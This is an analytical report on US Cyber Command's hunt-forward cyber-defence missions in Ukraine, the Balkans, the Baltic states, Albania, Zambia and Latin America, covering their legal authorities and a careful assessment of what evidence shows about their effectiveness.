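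The Pentagon must notify congressional committees of a "sensitive" cyber operation within 48 hours, whether it is offensive or defensive. To count as sensitive under the U.S. Code, an operation must be intended to have a cyber effect against a foreign country or terrorist organisation. It must also carry a significant risk, such as political retaliation or unintended damage, unless the defence secretary includes it for another reason. An ordinary hunt probably doesn't qualify because the team only observes, but disabling a Russian intelligence server could well qualify.

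Congress exempted training exercises from the 48-hour reporting rule if every country where the exercise is meant to have effects has consented, but it wrote no similar exemption for hunt-forward operations. If a team acted against a foreign government's malware instead of only observing, the host's consent alone would not excuse the Pentagon from reporting the action.

The armed services committees may know what Hartman's authority is. Since 2019 the defence secretary has had to notify them within 15 days when the president delegates to him a power over military cyber operations. He must also notify them when he approves a plan for using that power, and list the countries where it may apply. If the hunt-forward authority is such a delegation, the committees should have a description of it. If it comes from another kind of order, they may have to rely on the Pentagon's quarterly briefings.

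### Training and equipment aid

The Pentagon's main authority to train foreign governments' staff and give them equipment is section 333 of title 10, which requires the secretary of state's concurrence and advance notice to Congress. Section 394 requires neither, though the State Department has some say in practice through the embassy's role in arranging a hunt.

A training programme should leave the host's staff able to do more for themselves, and the host keeps any donated equipment. After a hunt, the team takes its equipment home, and the host has a list of intruders and weaknesses that it may not be able to deal with. Cyber Command's "service-like" powers to train and equip, which Nakasone also praised in 2023, apply to its own forces, not the host's.

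A visit can combine a hunt with training, since local staff often learn by working beside the Americans, but the host must consent to each part. An invitation to teach does not cover a search of a ministry's live network, even if the instructor offers the search as a demonstration.

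## What did the missions in Ukraine find, and did they blunt Russian attacks?

Cyber Command had sent four hunt-forward teams to Ukraine by the time Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Nearly all public information about them concerns the fourth, which found malware and many weaknesses. American and Ukrainian officials both say the team helped, but how much is hard to establish because neither government has published a record of what happened on the networks it searched.

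### The missions before the war

Ukraine's government networks were in poor shape when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. *What America Learned from Cyber War in Ukraine*, a 2024 study by Brooks for the Wilson Center research institute, describes underpaid staff, agencies that didn't share information, and heavy reliance on Russian software and equipment. Hackers cut off power to about 200,000 customers in December 2015 and attacked the grid again a year later. In 2017 Russian hackers released NotPetya, destructive malware that spread through a Ukrainian tax program and crippled companies around the world.

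The first hunt-forward team arrived the following year. Neither government appears to have published the dates or findings of the first three missions. Hartman told The Record only that each had gone a little better than the one before.

Ukraine received other American help in the same years. Soldiers from the California National Guard helped the Ukrainian military monitor and connect its networks, and some of the people Brooks interviewed rated this among the most fruitful work. The US development agency USAID ran a $37 million cybersecurity programme, but interviewees thought it achieved little for its size. Because so many projects were running at once, any later improvement in Ukraine's defences has several possible causes.

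### From ten people to thirty-nine

Cyber Command sent the fourth team on 2 December 2021. Nakasone later told an audience in Washington that its leader, a Marine Corps major, had orders to help the Ukrainians prepare for whatever might happen, according to C4ISRNET. Her advance party of ten stayed on, and the team grew to 39, according to Vergun's story for the Pentagon's news service, *Partnering With Ukraine on Cybersecurity Paid Off, Leaders Say*. It was the largest team Cyber Command had sent up to then.

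In The Record's *How a defend-forward operation gave Ukraine's SBU an edge over Russia*, Vitiuk, the SBU's cyber chief, said that the Ukrainians chose which systems to inspect, picking those they expected Russia to attack hardest. He said the joint teams examined the power grid, logistics and infrastructure, and military sites. Neither he nor Hartman has said how these correspond to the three networks where the Americans began.

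The teams found many vulnerabilities, which the Ukrainians then fixed. Dubynski, the deputy minister who had asked for the mission, told The Record that Russian hackers were familiar with many Ukrainian systems because engineers had installed much of the equipment in Soviet times.

### The January wipers

In mid-January 2022 Russia began destroying data on Ukrainian computers with a wiper, malware that erases a disk or makes it unreadable. The wiper, which Microsoft named WhisperGate, overwrote the master boot record, the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. It then demanded payment, as ordinary ransomware does. Patrick, a 20-year-old American operator on his first deployment, examined it with Ukrainian colleagues. They realised that the program could not reverse the encryption, so victims who paid would still have lost their data.

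Hartman said there were dozens of these attacks that month, and that the ransom message did little to hide Russia's responsibility. The US government was expecting attacks on American systems at the time, so the samples the team sent home were immediately useful there too.

It is less clear that the hunt team discovered WhisperGate. The Record reported that the team found Russian wiper malware a few weeks into the hunt. But Microsoft had set up a task force of about 100 people to prepare for the conflict, and Brooks recounts that the company spotted the January attacks itself. It warned the White House, which put it in touch with Ukrainian officials. Hartman also said the wipers did not strike any of the three networks his team was monitoring. The samples Patrick studied therefore probably came from other organisations' computers after the damage was done, so analysing them could help protect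 later targets but not the organisations already hit.

### When the team left, and whom it worked with

Vitiuk said the Americans left behind equipment that gave the SBU a better view of Ukrainian networks, and that this helped when Russia attacked the same systems just after the invasion. Teams normally take their hunt kit home, so this was either an exception or separate equipment. Vitiuk did not say whether Cyber Command could also see the data the equipment collected.

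The published accounts disagree on several details.

| Detail | What the accounts say | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten, then 39 (Vergun); some 40 (The Record); "several dozen" (Brooks) | Ten at first, 39 at the peak |
| Place | Kyiv (The Record and Vergun); western Ukraine (Brooks) | Kyiv, at least for most of the work |
| Time in Ukraine | Two months (Vitiuk); about 70 days (Brooks); until days before the invasion (Cyber National Mission Force); until the end of February (Hartman) | Early December until some time in February |
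| End of the operation | March 2022 (Cyber National Mission Force) | Includes remote support after the team had left |
| Ukrainian partner | "Ukrainian Cyber Command" (Cyber National Mission Force); the SBU (The Record) | The SBU, probably with some military specialists |

The team's departure date is the hardest to establish. Seventy days from 2 December is 10 February, two weeks before the invasion, which fits Vitiuk's two months but not Hartman's recollection. Brooks writes at one point that the team was just leaving as Western aid rushed in, and at another that it had gone home several weeks before the invasion. The Americans may have left in stages, though nobody has said so. Every account places the team in Ukraine during the January attacks, and none suggests that the hunt on the ground continued into the war.

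The Cyber National Mission Force said the operation ended in March, but also wrote that the team's work in the country stopped days before the invasion, so the last few weeks must have been remote. The Americans kept helping after that. In July 2022 the force and the SBU released new indicators of compromise, and Hartman said a year later that the exchange was still going on.

Dubynski regretted that Ukraine had never created a dedicated cyber force, which suggests that "Ukrainian Cyber Command" was a loose description of the partner. The name may refer to military staff who worked on the military sites in Vitiuk's list, while SBU specialists worked on the rest.

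### Ninety samples and six thousand indicators

The best-known figure about the mission comes from Dubynski, who told The Record in 2023 that the team "found, as far as I can remember, 90 malware samples" in Ukraine's critical networks. The American operators would not give a number.

Dubynski's figure is very close to the "more than 90" samples that Cyber Command had already reported releasing from all its missions between 2018 and 2022. Both could be right, since the command doesn't publish everything its teams find. But he was speaking from memory and might have been recalling the published total. No public document appears to confirm or rule out his figure, so it is a weak basis for any argument about the mission's success.

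Even if he was right, The Record exaggerated by comparing the number to the discovery of 90 previously unknown types of bomb. A sample is one file, and many samples can be copies or slightly altered versions of the same program. In *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Bateman (2022) estimates that Russia used eight to ten distinct families of destructive malware in the first few months of the war. Researchers' lists of notable wipers used anywhere in the world between 2012 and early 2022 contain between six and eighteen. Ninety new kinds of wiper in one country would have been several times the known total. Ninety samples would more plausibly be a few wipers in various versions, along with ordinary spying tools.

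Hartman's figure of more than 6,000 shared indicators includes material from private companies and from after the team left, so it is not a count of what the team found in Kyiv. The total also doesn't show how useful the indicators were, because an internet address that Russian hackers have abandoned counts as much as one they still use. The number of indicators that led someone to an intruder they had not already noticed would be more informative.

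### What the officials claim

Vitiuk gave the most favourable Ukrainian testimony. The Record's main article reported him as saying that some Russian attacks succeeded but that the hunt-forward operation had derailed many. He was more cautious in the interview transcript, which the outlet edited for length. The interviewer asked whether the teams had quietly removed the Russians' hidden access, so that nothing happened when the Russians tried to launch an attack. "Sometimes it works just as you described," Vitiuk answered. He also credited eight years of Ukrainian experience and the partnership with Cyber Command.

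He also cited as evidence that Russian hackers attacked pharmacies and toy shops in the first weeks of the war. He took this as a sign that they had lost their access to more important targets and were attacking whatever they could to satisfy their orders. He may be right, but hackers who had already used their best access in the opening attacks would have behaved the same way.

According to Pincus, in *The Future of Cyberwar is being Shaped in Ukraine*, senior Pentagon official John Plumb said in September 2023 that Ukraine credited a hunt on its rail networks with keeping the trains running early in the invasion, which let nearly a million civilians escape. If this is true, it matters more than how much malware the teams found. However, Plumb was relaying a Ukrainian judgement and did not name its source. Vitiuk's list includes logistics but does not mention railways. To assess the claim,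 one would need to know what the team found on the rail networks and whether Russia tried to disable them.

In October 2022, Nakasone said the American presence was "a contributing factor" in blunting Russia's attacks but certainly not the key reason, C4ISRNET reported. Two months later, the Pentagon's news service reported that the mission had "paid off big-time". Nakasone's more modest assessment seems about right, and it carries some weight because he had every reason to claim more.

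All of these people had reason to give a favourable account. Bateman points out that Kyiv needed to look successful to keep up morale at home and support abroad, and that Ukrainian officials had sometimes made implausible claims about their cyber defence. Cyber Command was presenting hunt-forward missions to Congress and to future hosts.

### The other explanations

Russian hacking did less damage to Ukraine than many people had feared. In December 2022, Bateman listed 25 factors that might explain this and rated the importance of each. Six got a "high" rating. Two concern Russia, whose cyber forces were too small for a war of that size and were slow to replace the tools they used up. The other four are Ukraine's naturally resilient internet, the move of government data to foreign cloud servers, help from security companies, and Starlink satellite terminals. American and NATO operations,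 including hunt-forward missions, were the only factor rated "unknown", because there was no public information about their extent or effect. Vitiuk and Hartman have said more since, but not enough for a firm rating.

The timing of the attacks fits the explanation that Russia ran short of tools. Microsoft counted 22 organisations hit by destructive attacks in the first week of the invasion, then about three a week for the next five weeks, and about one a week from mid-April to late June. The attacks peaked when they relied most on hidden access that the hackers had prepared beforehand. If the hunt had removed that access across the country, it should have weakened the opening attacks most. The figures show no sign of a large national effect, though the attacks might have been worse without the hunt, and a team on three networks could hardly have protected a whole country.

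Analysts disagree about how much poor Russian planning mattered. *Cyber War and Ukraine*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the hacking as poorly coordinated with Russia's military action. Bateman agrees about most of the war but considers the first day an exception. An hour before the invasion, Russian military intelligence disabled thousands of satellite modems belonging to customers of Viasat, an American company. The hackers broke into the management system of a commercial network whose ground equipment an Italian firm operated. Ukraine's invitation did not cover that network, so a hunt-forward team in Kyiv could not have stopped the attack.

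Ukraine also deserves much of the credit. *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023), from the London defence institute IISS, attributes the result to the strong, layered defence Kyiv had built. Everyone Brooks interviewed agreed that Ukrainians had done the vast majority of the work on their own systems. Ukraine suffered three exceptionally damaging cyberattacks between 2015 and 2017, but none as serious from 2018 until the invasion. Bateman treats this as suggestive evidence that years of Ukrainian and foreign investment had worked. Hunt-forward missions also began in 2018, so the same improvement could equally be cited in their favour, and the dates alone can't show whether the missions or the investment contributed more.

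The private companies' work is better documented, though they had a commercial interest in reporting success. Microsoft said its software had used machine learning to recognise and stop attacks before any person knew about the malware. Amazon helped to move government databases abroad, but this cannot have blunted attacks in the first days of the war, because Ukrainian law banned such transfers until parliament changed it after the invasion.

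One later attack shows how hard it is to judge the hunt's effect. On 8 April 2022, Russian military intelligence tried to cut the power in a Ukrainian region, using malware inside a utility's network. Ukraine's national emergency response team and ESET, a Slovak security company, caught the attack in progress. A Ukrainian official said it would have left 1.5 to 2 million people without power. The intruders had entered the network in February or earlier, at about the time the American team was leaving. The SBU and the Americans had inspected parts of the power grid, but they may not have searched this utility, the Russians may have broken in after the search, or the hunters may have missed them. Without a list of the networks searched, outsiders can't tell whether the hunt failed.

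Bateman concludes that Russia's poor results had more causes than were needed to produce them. Russia would probably have gained little from its hacking even without one or two of them. The mission could therefore have protected its three networks very well without visibly changing the course of the war.

### Why three untouched networks prove little

Hartman's strongest piece of evidence was that the January wipers did not hit the three networks, but he said he was "not claiming credit" for that. He was right to be careful, because most Ukrainian networks escaped the wipers without any help from Cyber Command.

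Suppose, for illustration, that Ukraine had 1,000 important networks and the wipers struck 40 of them. Three networks picked at random would have had an 88 per cent chance of all escaping, even if nobody had done anything to protect them. The survival of three networks that a mission had worked on would therefore be almost no evidence that the mission had protected them.

However, the Ukrainians chose systems they expected Russia to attack, rather than picking at random. If each of the three had an independent one-in-two chance of being attacked, all three would have escaped by chance only one time in eight, which would make the evidence stronger. How strong it is depends on how likely Russia was to attack those networks in January, which nobody outside the two governments can estimate with any confidence.

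Hartman said the networks were not subject to the attacks at all, which is different from saying that they withstood them. Even a network with better defences should show signs of attempted attacks. If there were no attempts, the Russians may have had other targets, or may have been saving these networks for the invasion. They may also have noticed the hunters and gone elsewhere, in which case the mission protected the networks it searched but the Russians attacked another organisation instead.

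Vitiuk's account is more promising, because he says that Russia did attack the inspected systems after the invasion. To show that the hunt made a difference, he would need to compare them with similar systems that the teams had not inspected, ideally networks that Ukraine had nominated but the team had no time to search. For each group, the SBU could record the number of attempted attacks, the proportion that succeeded, the time it took to notice them and the hours of service lost. If the inspected systems did clearly better against similar attacks, that would be good evidence that the mission helped. The evidence would be stronger if the nominated networks to search first had been chosen by lot, because the choice could not then have favoured the best-run ones. Three networks are too few for a reliable result, so Cyber Command would have to combine the records of many missions.

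A single well-documented case could also be persuasive. Suppose the joint team deleted a hidden web shell from a railway server in January, and the server's logs recorded a Russian-controlled computer trying and failing to use it on the morning of the invasion. The logs would show that the hunt had removed access Russia still wanted, and they would be much stronger evidence than an official's recollection. Vitiuk's "sometimes" implies that the SBU knows of such cases. The SBU could publish one with the names and addresses removed, and Russia would now learn little that it had not discovered when the attack failed.

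## What did Montenegro, Lithuania and other hosts invite, and what followed?

Montenegro invited hunt-forward teams in 2018 and 2019, and in August 2022 it suffered its largest cyberattack to date. Lithuania had two missions, on different ministries' networks. Albania received a team after a damaging attack by Iranian hackers. Estonia wanted an independent check of its military networks. Officials have explained most of these invitations fairly fully but have said much less about what the teams found.

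### Montenegro before the 2020 elections

In 2016, one day before an election fought over closer ties with NATO or with Russia, Montenegro's government announced that it had foiled a Russian-backed coup, according to CSIS's *Russia Aims at Montenegro*. A court found that Russian agents had tried to keep the country out of NATO, but an appeals court later annulled the verdict and ordered a retrial. Montenegro joined the alliance in June 2017, and CSIS reports that hundreds of Russian cyberattacks followed.

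The first American team worked in Podgorica for a few weeks around September 2018. U.S. European Command's *U.S., Montenegro conduct groundbreaking cyber defense cooperation* (2018) called the visit "Cyber Defense Security Cooperation" and did not use the term hunt-forward. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command deployed personnel to Estonia to protect elections against Russian threat* (2020) later listed the visit among the first hunt-forward missions, along with those to Ukraine and North Macedonia.

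According to The Record's *Cyber Command sent a 'hunt forward' team to help Lithuania*, the United States did not reveal its hunt-forward missions until 2019. European Command had published an account of the Montenegro visit on 3 October 2018, before the term "hunt forward" was public. Later American visits to Latin America are hard to classify because they, too, were made public without that label.

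A spokesperson for Montenegro's defence ministry explained the 2018 invitation by saying that the country was small and NATO's newest member, while the United States had many experts. The ministry wanted help identifying new risks and hoped to agree a long-term schedule for further work. The spokesperson also said that such cooperation would "strengthen sovereignty", whereas Japan had kept an American team off its networks partly because the team belonged to a foreign military. The American team leader in Montenegro said the two sides had worked through "identifying what happened", which suggests that they investigated at least one real incident.

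In U.S. Cyber Command's October 2019 announcement, Montenegro's defence minister, Predrag Bošković, said his country had been among the first in Europe to face unconventional attacks on its democracy. He said Montenegro wanted to use American resources to protect democracy in the Western Balkans.

Neither announcement identifies the networks. The first team worked on "key national networks" and the second on "critical networks and platforms", phrases that could cover an election commission, the army or the power grid. The 2018 announcement mentions Montenegrin military and civilian specialists but doesn't name their agencies.

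Cyber Command linked the second mission to the elections that both countries held in 2020. It is not public whether the team found anything that election officials in either country could use.

In Montenegro, a coalition that CSIS describes as pro-Serbian and pro-Russian came to power that year, ending decades of rule by the pro-NATO party that had governed during both missions. CSIS does not link the result to hacking, but the change shows another risk for a host. The Americans still had what they had learned about the government's networks after the government that agreed to let them in had lost power.

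Even less is public about North Macedonia, which hosted its first mission before joining NATO. No official appears to have disclosed the networks, the partner agency or the results.

### The attack of August 2022

The 2022 attack on Montenegro crippled state-run transport services, water and electricity systems and online platforms for several days, according to CSIS. Maraš Dukaj, the minister of public administration, said the country had never seen an attack of that size. The government attributed it to Cuba ransomware, a criminal gang based in Russia, while the country's security agency and defence minister blamed Russia itself.

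The FBI sent its Cyber Action Team, a rapid-response unit, and France sent specialists from what CSIS calls its "National Security Agency", presumably ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. The two teams helped local staff with forensics, incident response and remediation. Britain helped Montenegro strengthen its defences.

CSIS does not mention a Cyber Command team among the helpers. Montenegro's systems were already down, so instead of a hunt it needed people who could help restore them and collect evidence. A police agency and a civilian cybersecurity agency suited that work, especially if the attackers were criminals.

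The attack doesn't show that the earlier missions failed. A hunt can find intruders who are on the network at the time and give the host a list of weaknesses to fix. Three years later, some of the staff will have left, the ministries will have bought new software and the intruders will have changed their methods. The teams also went to Montenegro to look for state hackers who threatened American elections, so they might not have searched for ransomware gangs at all.

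It would be more worrying if the attackers had used a weakness that the Americans had already pointed out, because that would mean Montenegro had not acted on the hunt's findings. Montenegro could check this by comparing the 2018 and 2019 findings with the 2022 forensic reports. Neither government appears to have published such a comparison.

The defence ministry seems to have fared better, as its systems did not suffer a serious breach. CSIS credits cybersecurity support that NATO had given earlier. NATO sent its first Counter Hybrid Support Team to Montenegro in 2019, the year of the second American mission. The Americans may deserve some credit too, since the defence ministry spoke for Montenegro in 2018, but the announcements don't show whether either team searched the ministry's own networks. Defence ministries also usually protect their networks better than transport services do, and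 it isn't public how hard the attackers tried to breach this one.

### Lithuania, 2022 and 2023

The first Lithuanian mission lasted three months and ended in early May 2022, so it must have begun around the start of February. C4ISRNET's *US cyber squad boosts Lithuanian defenses amid Russian threat* (2022) confirms that the team was working before Russia invaded Ukraine later that month. Hartman, then the CNMF's commander, told The Record that the hunt "was moved up in the queue" because of the Russian threat to the Baltic states.

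A queue implies that more governments wanted teams than Cyber Command could serve at once. Lithuania had probably asked before the crisis, and the crisis then determined when its team arrived. Some other host presumably waited longer. A government that sees no immediate danger could therefore have its agreed date postponed when a neighbour's situation gets worse, which is a good reason to keep some threat-hunting ability of its own.

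The U.S. team searched Lithuania's national defence systems and the foreign ministry's networks, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *U.S. conducts first Hunt Forward Operation in Lithuania* (2022). The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence named two of its own bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the IT Service, as the local partners, so its specialists were helping a foreign team search another ministry's network. This may have been routine for a national cybersecurity centre, but the announcement leaves out how the foreign ministry agreed to the search.

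The two countries had already worked together on cyber defence. The Pennsylvania National Guard helped the same centre with election security in 2019 and sent experts again in November 2021. In the summer of 2021, Lithuania opened a Regional Cyber Defence Centre, its main platform for practical work with the Americans. Ukraine and Georgia later joined it.

Lithuania announced the mission almost as soon as it ended, which The Record described as rare. Deputy defence minister Abukevičius said the mission had given everyone involved "a wealth of intelligence and skills", but neither Lithuania nor the United States described an intruder or a weakness. The announcement may still have been useful, because in the spring of 2022 a Baltic government had good reason to show Moscow that American specialists had just spent three months on its networks.

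In 2023 a second team spent months with the Interior Ministry's Information Technology and Communications Department. The department identified the networks and ranked them, according to U.S. Cyber Command. Ranking matters because a team may not have time to check every network. If a department ranks a police database first and a public website last, the team will skip the website when the work takes longer than planned.

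The second team in Lithuania went to a different ministry. This suggests that the government found the first search useful and wanted another part of the state to have one, not that it still couldn't manage without help. In their joint announcement, U.S. Cyber Command and the Interior Ministry did not say whether the defence and foreign ministries were still clean in 2023, or whether those ministries' own staff had checked. Arnoldas Abramavičius, the vice-minister, said only that he believed the results would benefit both sides.

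### Albania, after the damage

Albania invited a team after Iranian hackers attacked its government twice. The first attack, in July 2022, knocked some government services offline shortly before a conference that members of an exiled Iranian opposition group planned to attend. The second, in September, hit the system that automates passport checks and searches for fugitives. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran, and some speculated that it might invoke NATO's mutual defence clause.

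According to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania* (2023), two dozen people deployed to Albania after the September attack and came home before the end of the year. The mission lasted three months, so they must have arrived by about the start of October. This suggests the two governments arranged it in a few weeks, although they may have been talking since July. It was the first publicly disclosed mission aimed at Iranian rather than Russian hackers.

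A hunt was still useful at that point because the Iranians had been inside the networks for more than a year, according to CISA. A government normally recovers from an attack by restoring its systems from backups, but backups made after the break-in can also restore the intruder's access. Someone has to find out when the break-in happened and what else the intruder left behind before the government can trust the restored systems.

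Albania seems to have wanted the Americans to check its work. U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023) quotes Mirlinda Karçanaj, who heads the agency that runs the state's information systems, as saying that the Americans "made us feel safe by assuring that we have followed all the right steps". It adds that the team gave the government its technical findings. The team hunted only on networks that Albania had chosen and opened to it. A spokesperson would not tell The Record the number or type of networks.

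It is unclear whether the team found any Iranian access that Albania had missed. Reassurance from a skilled team is useful either way, but a host also needs to know what it is based on. Three months spent searching two servers would justify much less confidence than three months spent searching the whole government network.

### Estonia and Croatia

Estonia invited an American team although it had a capable cyber force of its own. It had strengthened its defences and set up a military cyber command after crippling attacks in 2007, which are widely blamed on Russian hackers. From 23 September to 6 November 2020, that command and the American team searched the Estonian Defence Forces' networks. Margus Matt, the defence ministry official responsible for cyber defence, said in U.S. Cyber Command's *Hunt Forward Estonia* (2020) that the mission had given his country "an independent assessment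 on our networks".

The hunters found nothing malicious. Estonian officials said so openly, and Hartman called the networks "very well defended", according to the American Security Council Foundation's *US, Estonia partnered to search out cyber threat from Russia*, a repost of an Associated Press story. Mihkel Tikk, the deputy commander of Estonia's cyber command, said the Estonians had still learned how the Americans run such operations, which was useful because they were developing their own.

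Finding no intruder is good news for a host, but how good depends on the quality of the search. As an invented example, suppose Estonian officials had thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden intruder, and that the team had an 80 per cent chance of finding one if it was there. If the team found nothing in six weeks, the chance of an intruder would fall to about 5 per cent. If the team had only a 50 per cent chance of finding one, the figure would be about 11 per cent. A host should therefore ask how much of its network the team managed to see.

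Cyber Command wanted early warning of Russian methods before the US presidential election on 3 November. CyberScoop reported that the mission's effect on the election was unclear. The team had no intruder to study, so any benefit probably came from learning how Estonia defends itself. Estonian officials also thought the visit might deter Russia. Thomas Wingfield, a Pentagon official, dismissed the worry that it could provoke Moscow instead, saying that inaction in cyberspace contributes more to escalation than "reasonable action" does.

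In his statement about Estonia, Hartman said the teams "hunt, identify and mitigate" malware. In later announcements about Croatia and Albania, Cyber Command described mitigation as the host's job. The command may have tightened its rules in the meantime, or Hartman may have been speaking loosely. The distinction made no practical difference in Estonia, because there was nothing to remove.

Croatia's civilian intelligence service, the Security and Intelligence Agency, hosted the American team, which worked with the agency's Cyber Security Centre until about July 2022. The team leader told U.S. European Command that he was impressed by the centre's organisation and "visibility", meaning how much of the networks it could see. The team searched "prioritized networks of national significance", but the announcement does not specify what prompted the visit. Daniel Markić, the agency's director,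 said the two countries faced the same adversaries. In N1's *International cooperation key to cyberspace protection, says SOA head* (2022), he added that American experience had shown how important it was to take an active part in protecting critical infrastructure.

An intelligence service is in some ways the best-placed host because its officers know how spies work, so they are more likely than a transport ministry's technicians to notice if a visiting team collects too much information. But it may also be the least inclined to tell its country's public what the team did.

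### Zambia, outside any alliance

Cyber Command conducted the Zambian mission in 2023 but did not announce it until May 2024 (Matishak, 2024, *US Cyber Command conducted first Zambia 'hunt forward' mission last year*). Zambia is not a treaty ally of the United States. The American ambassador, Michael Gonzales, traced the cooperation to joint work on international peacekeeping.

The partner was the Zambian Information and Communications Technology Authority (ZICTA), which regulates telecommunications and the post and oversees cybersecurity. U.S. Cyber Command said the search took place on "the partner's network", which could mean ZICTA's office network or a wider government system. If the search included equipment on the much larger networks of the telephone companies ZICTA supervises, those companies' consent would matter as well as the government's.

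The team found one vulnerability, which the Zambians fixed on American advice. A spokesperson refused to describe it or say how large the team was. Cyber Command presented the vulnerability as an example, so there may have been others. If it was the only one, it was a small result for three months' work. Cyber Command did not name an adversary in its announcement.

When a mission ends, the American operators give the host a technical report of their analysis, so the host does not have to rely only on its own staff's notes. The report helps with repairs but would not necessarily list the files the team copied, so a host worried about spying should request that list separately.

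### Latin America and the "joint reviews"

Cyber Command finished its first hunt-forward mission in Latin America around June 2023 but did not name the country. Over the next two years, three governments in the region announced that joint reviews with the United States had found Chinese intruders on their networks.

In November 2024, a "joint cyber security review" by Paraguay and US Southern Command, the American military headquarters for the region, found the espionage group Flax Typhoon in Paraguayan government systems, according to the command's *U.S. Strengthens Cybersecurity Partnership with Paraguay* (2024). TEDIC's *Paraguay in Cyberspace* identifies the victim as the foreign ministry. Gustavo Villate, Paraguay's technology minister, said the intruders wanted strategic, diplomatic and government communications, and that the two countries had neutralised the threat.

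His account comes from *US, Paraguay Strengthen Cybersecurity, Foil China State Espionage Threat*, an article in Diálogo Américas, which is not an independent source because Southern Command publishes it. The article also reports that Washington had promised $3.1 million for the Paraguayan armed forces' cyber defences five months earlier. Flax Typhoon has a motive to target Paraguay, because Microsoft has found that the group concentrates on Taiwan and its allies, and Paraguay is Taiwan's last diplomatic ally in South America.

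On 17 December 2024, Costa Rica's presidency and the US embassy announced that a review of critical infrastructure had revealed intrusions into telecommunications and technology systems by groups based in China, according to Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica, US Cybersecurity Collaboration Uncovers Chinese Espionage*. The Tico Times' *Costa Rica and U.S. Jointly Identify Alleged Cyber Intrusions from China* (2024) noted that the statement gave neither the number of attacks nor the names of the victims. Outsiders can't test the attribution because so little detail is public. The Chinese embassy objected to the "politicization" of cybersecurity.

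The intrusion in Guatemala, which recognises Taiwan, was the longest known of the three. The foreign ministry said Chinese hackers were in its systems from September 2022 to February 2025, and Southern Command identified them as the group APT-15. President Bernardo Arévalo disclosed the discovery in April 2025 during Southern Defender, a regional exercise, and suggested that such exercises had helped to reveal the hackers. But Diálogo Américas' *Guatemala, US Thwart China Spy Threat* (2025) dates the exercise to 26 April to 9 May, well after the intrusion had ended, and credits Southern Command's review with the detection.

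None of the three governments appears to have called its review a hunt-forward operation. The best evidence that some of the reviews were hunt-forward operations is a written statement to senators by Dan Caine, then the nominee for chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. He said hunt-forward missions in Southern Command's region had found Chinese malware on several partners' networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Cybercom discovered Chinese malware in South American nations* (2025). He named no country, and Cyber Command would neither confirm nor deny his statement.

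U.S. Southern Command also sends "Joint Combatant-Command Cyber Assessment Teams", which its *Advancing Space and Cyber Defense* lists separately from defend-forward operations. One of these teams spent five days in Paraguay in June 2023 assessing the armed forces' networks, policies and procedures, according to the U.S. Army's *Massachusetts Guard, Paraguay Partner for Cyber Training* (2023). That work could also naturally be called a "review".

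At least one of the three reviews was probably a hunt-forward operation. They found hidden spies on live networks, as hunt teams aim to do, and a short visit to check policies would be less likely to uncover an intruder who had gone unnoticed for two years. Caine made his statement after Paraguay and Costa Rica had gone public, so he may have meant them, but he could equally have meant missions that remain secret. Until a government or Cyber Command confirms that a review was a hunt-forward operation, all three belong in a separate category from confirmed missions.

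Costa Rica's later experience resembles Montenegro's. In March 2026 officials disclosed an attack on ICE, the state electricity and telecommunications company, and again pointed to China. According to The Tico Times' *China Rejects Cyber Espionage Accusations Targeting Costa Rica ICE Utility* (2026), the company said its services and sensitive customer data were unaffected and the US government was helping with the investigation. China's embassy rejected the accusation and said Costa Rica had sent it no evidence. The 2024 review had looked at telecommunications systems, but officials have not said publicly whether these included ICE's. The attackers may have broken in afterwards, or the review may have missed them.

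### The hosts compared

The table covers publicly described missions outside Ukraine and Latvia. "No findings" means officials published none, though the team may well have found something.

| Host | Date | Trigger | Partner agency | Networks | Length | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 2018 | Russian pressure; US midterm elections | Not named, though the defence ministry spoke for the host | "Key national networks" | A few weeks | No findings |
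| North Macedonia | 2018 | US midterm elections | Not named | Not named | Not given | No findings |
| Montenegro | 2019 | Signs of a break-in, according to Nakasone and Sulmeyer; both countries' 2020 elections | Not named | "Critical networks and platforms" | Not given | No findings |
| Estonia | September–November 2020 | Independent check; US election | Defence Forces Cyber Command | Defence Forces' networks | Six weeks | Nothing malicious found |
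| Lithuania | February–May 2022 | Russian threat | National Cyber Security Centre and defence ministry's IT Service | Defence systems and foreign ministry | Three months | No findings |
| Croatia | Until about July 2022 | Not given | Security and Intelligence Agency | "Prioritized networks of national significance" | Not given | No findings |
| Albania | Autumn 2022 | Two Iranian attacks | National Agency for Information Society | Chosen by Albania, not named | Three months | No findings |
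| Lithuania | 2023 | Lessons of the war in Ukraine | Interior Ministry's IT department | Ranked by the department, not named | "Months" | No findings |
| Zambia | 2023 | Not given | ZICTA | "The partner's network" | About three months | One vulnerability, since fixed |
| Unnamed Latin American country | Around June 2023 | Not given | Not named | Not named | Not given | No findings |
| Paraguay (unconfirmed) | 2024 | Wider cyber cooperation | Technology ministry | Government systems | Not given | Flax Typhoon |
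| Costa Rica (unconfirmed) | 2024 | Review of critical infrastructure | Not named | Telecommunications and technology systems | Not given | Groups based in China |
| Guatemala (unconfirmed) | By February 2025 | Wider cyber cooperation | Not named | Government networks, including the foreign ministry | Not given | APT-15 |

None of the confirmed missions in the table led to a public announcement that the hunters had found a particular intruder, whereas all three unconfirmed reviews did. This may reflect a choice about publicity more than a difference in the work. The host must approve any announcement, and it might agree to name the Chinese hackers but not the kind of American team that found them.

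The sample is also small. By May 2024 the CNMF had hunted in 28 countries, and officials had publicly named at least nine of them: the seven confirmed hosts in the table, Ukraine and Latvia. Eight of the nine are in Europe and seven are now NATO members. None is in Asia or the Middle East, although GovCIO Media reported that Cyber Command had sent teams to both regions to study Chinese and Iranian methods. Public sources seem to give locations for only four of the 22 missions in 2023: Latvia, Lithuania, Zambia and the unnamed Latin American country.

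The missions that governments announce are unlikely to be typical, because failed and disputed ones are probably underreported. A host benefits from publicity when the visit went smoothly and its voters already distrust the suspected intruder, but not from revealing that the team found default passwords across the tax office or that the two sides disagreed over data. Cyber Command also has an interest in publicising successes, since Congress authorised an extra $44 million for these missions in the defence policy bill for 2023.

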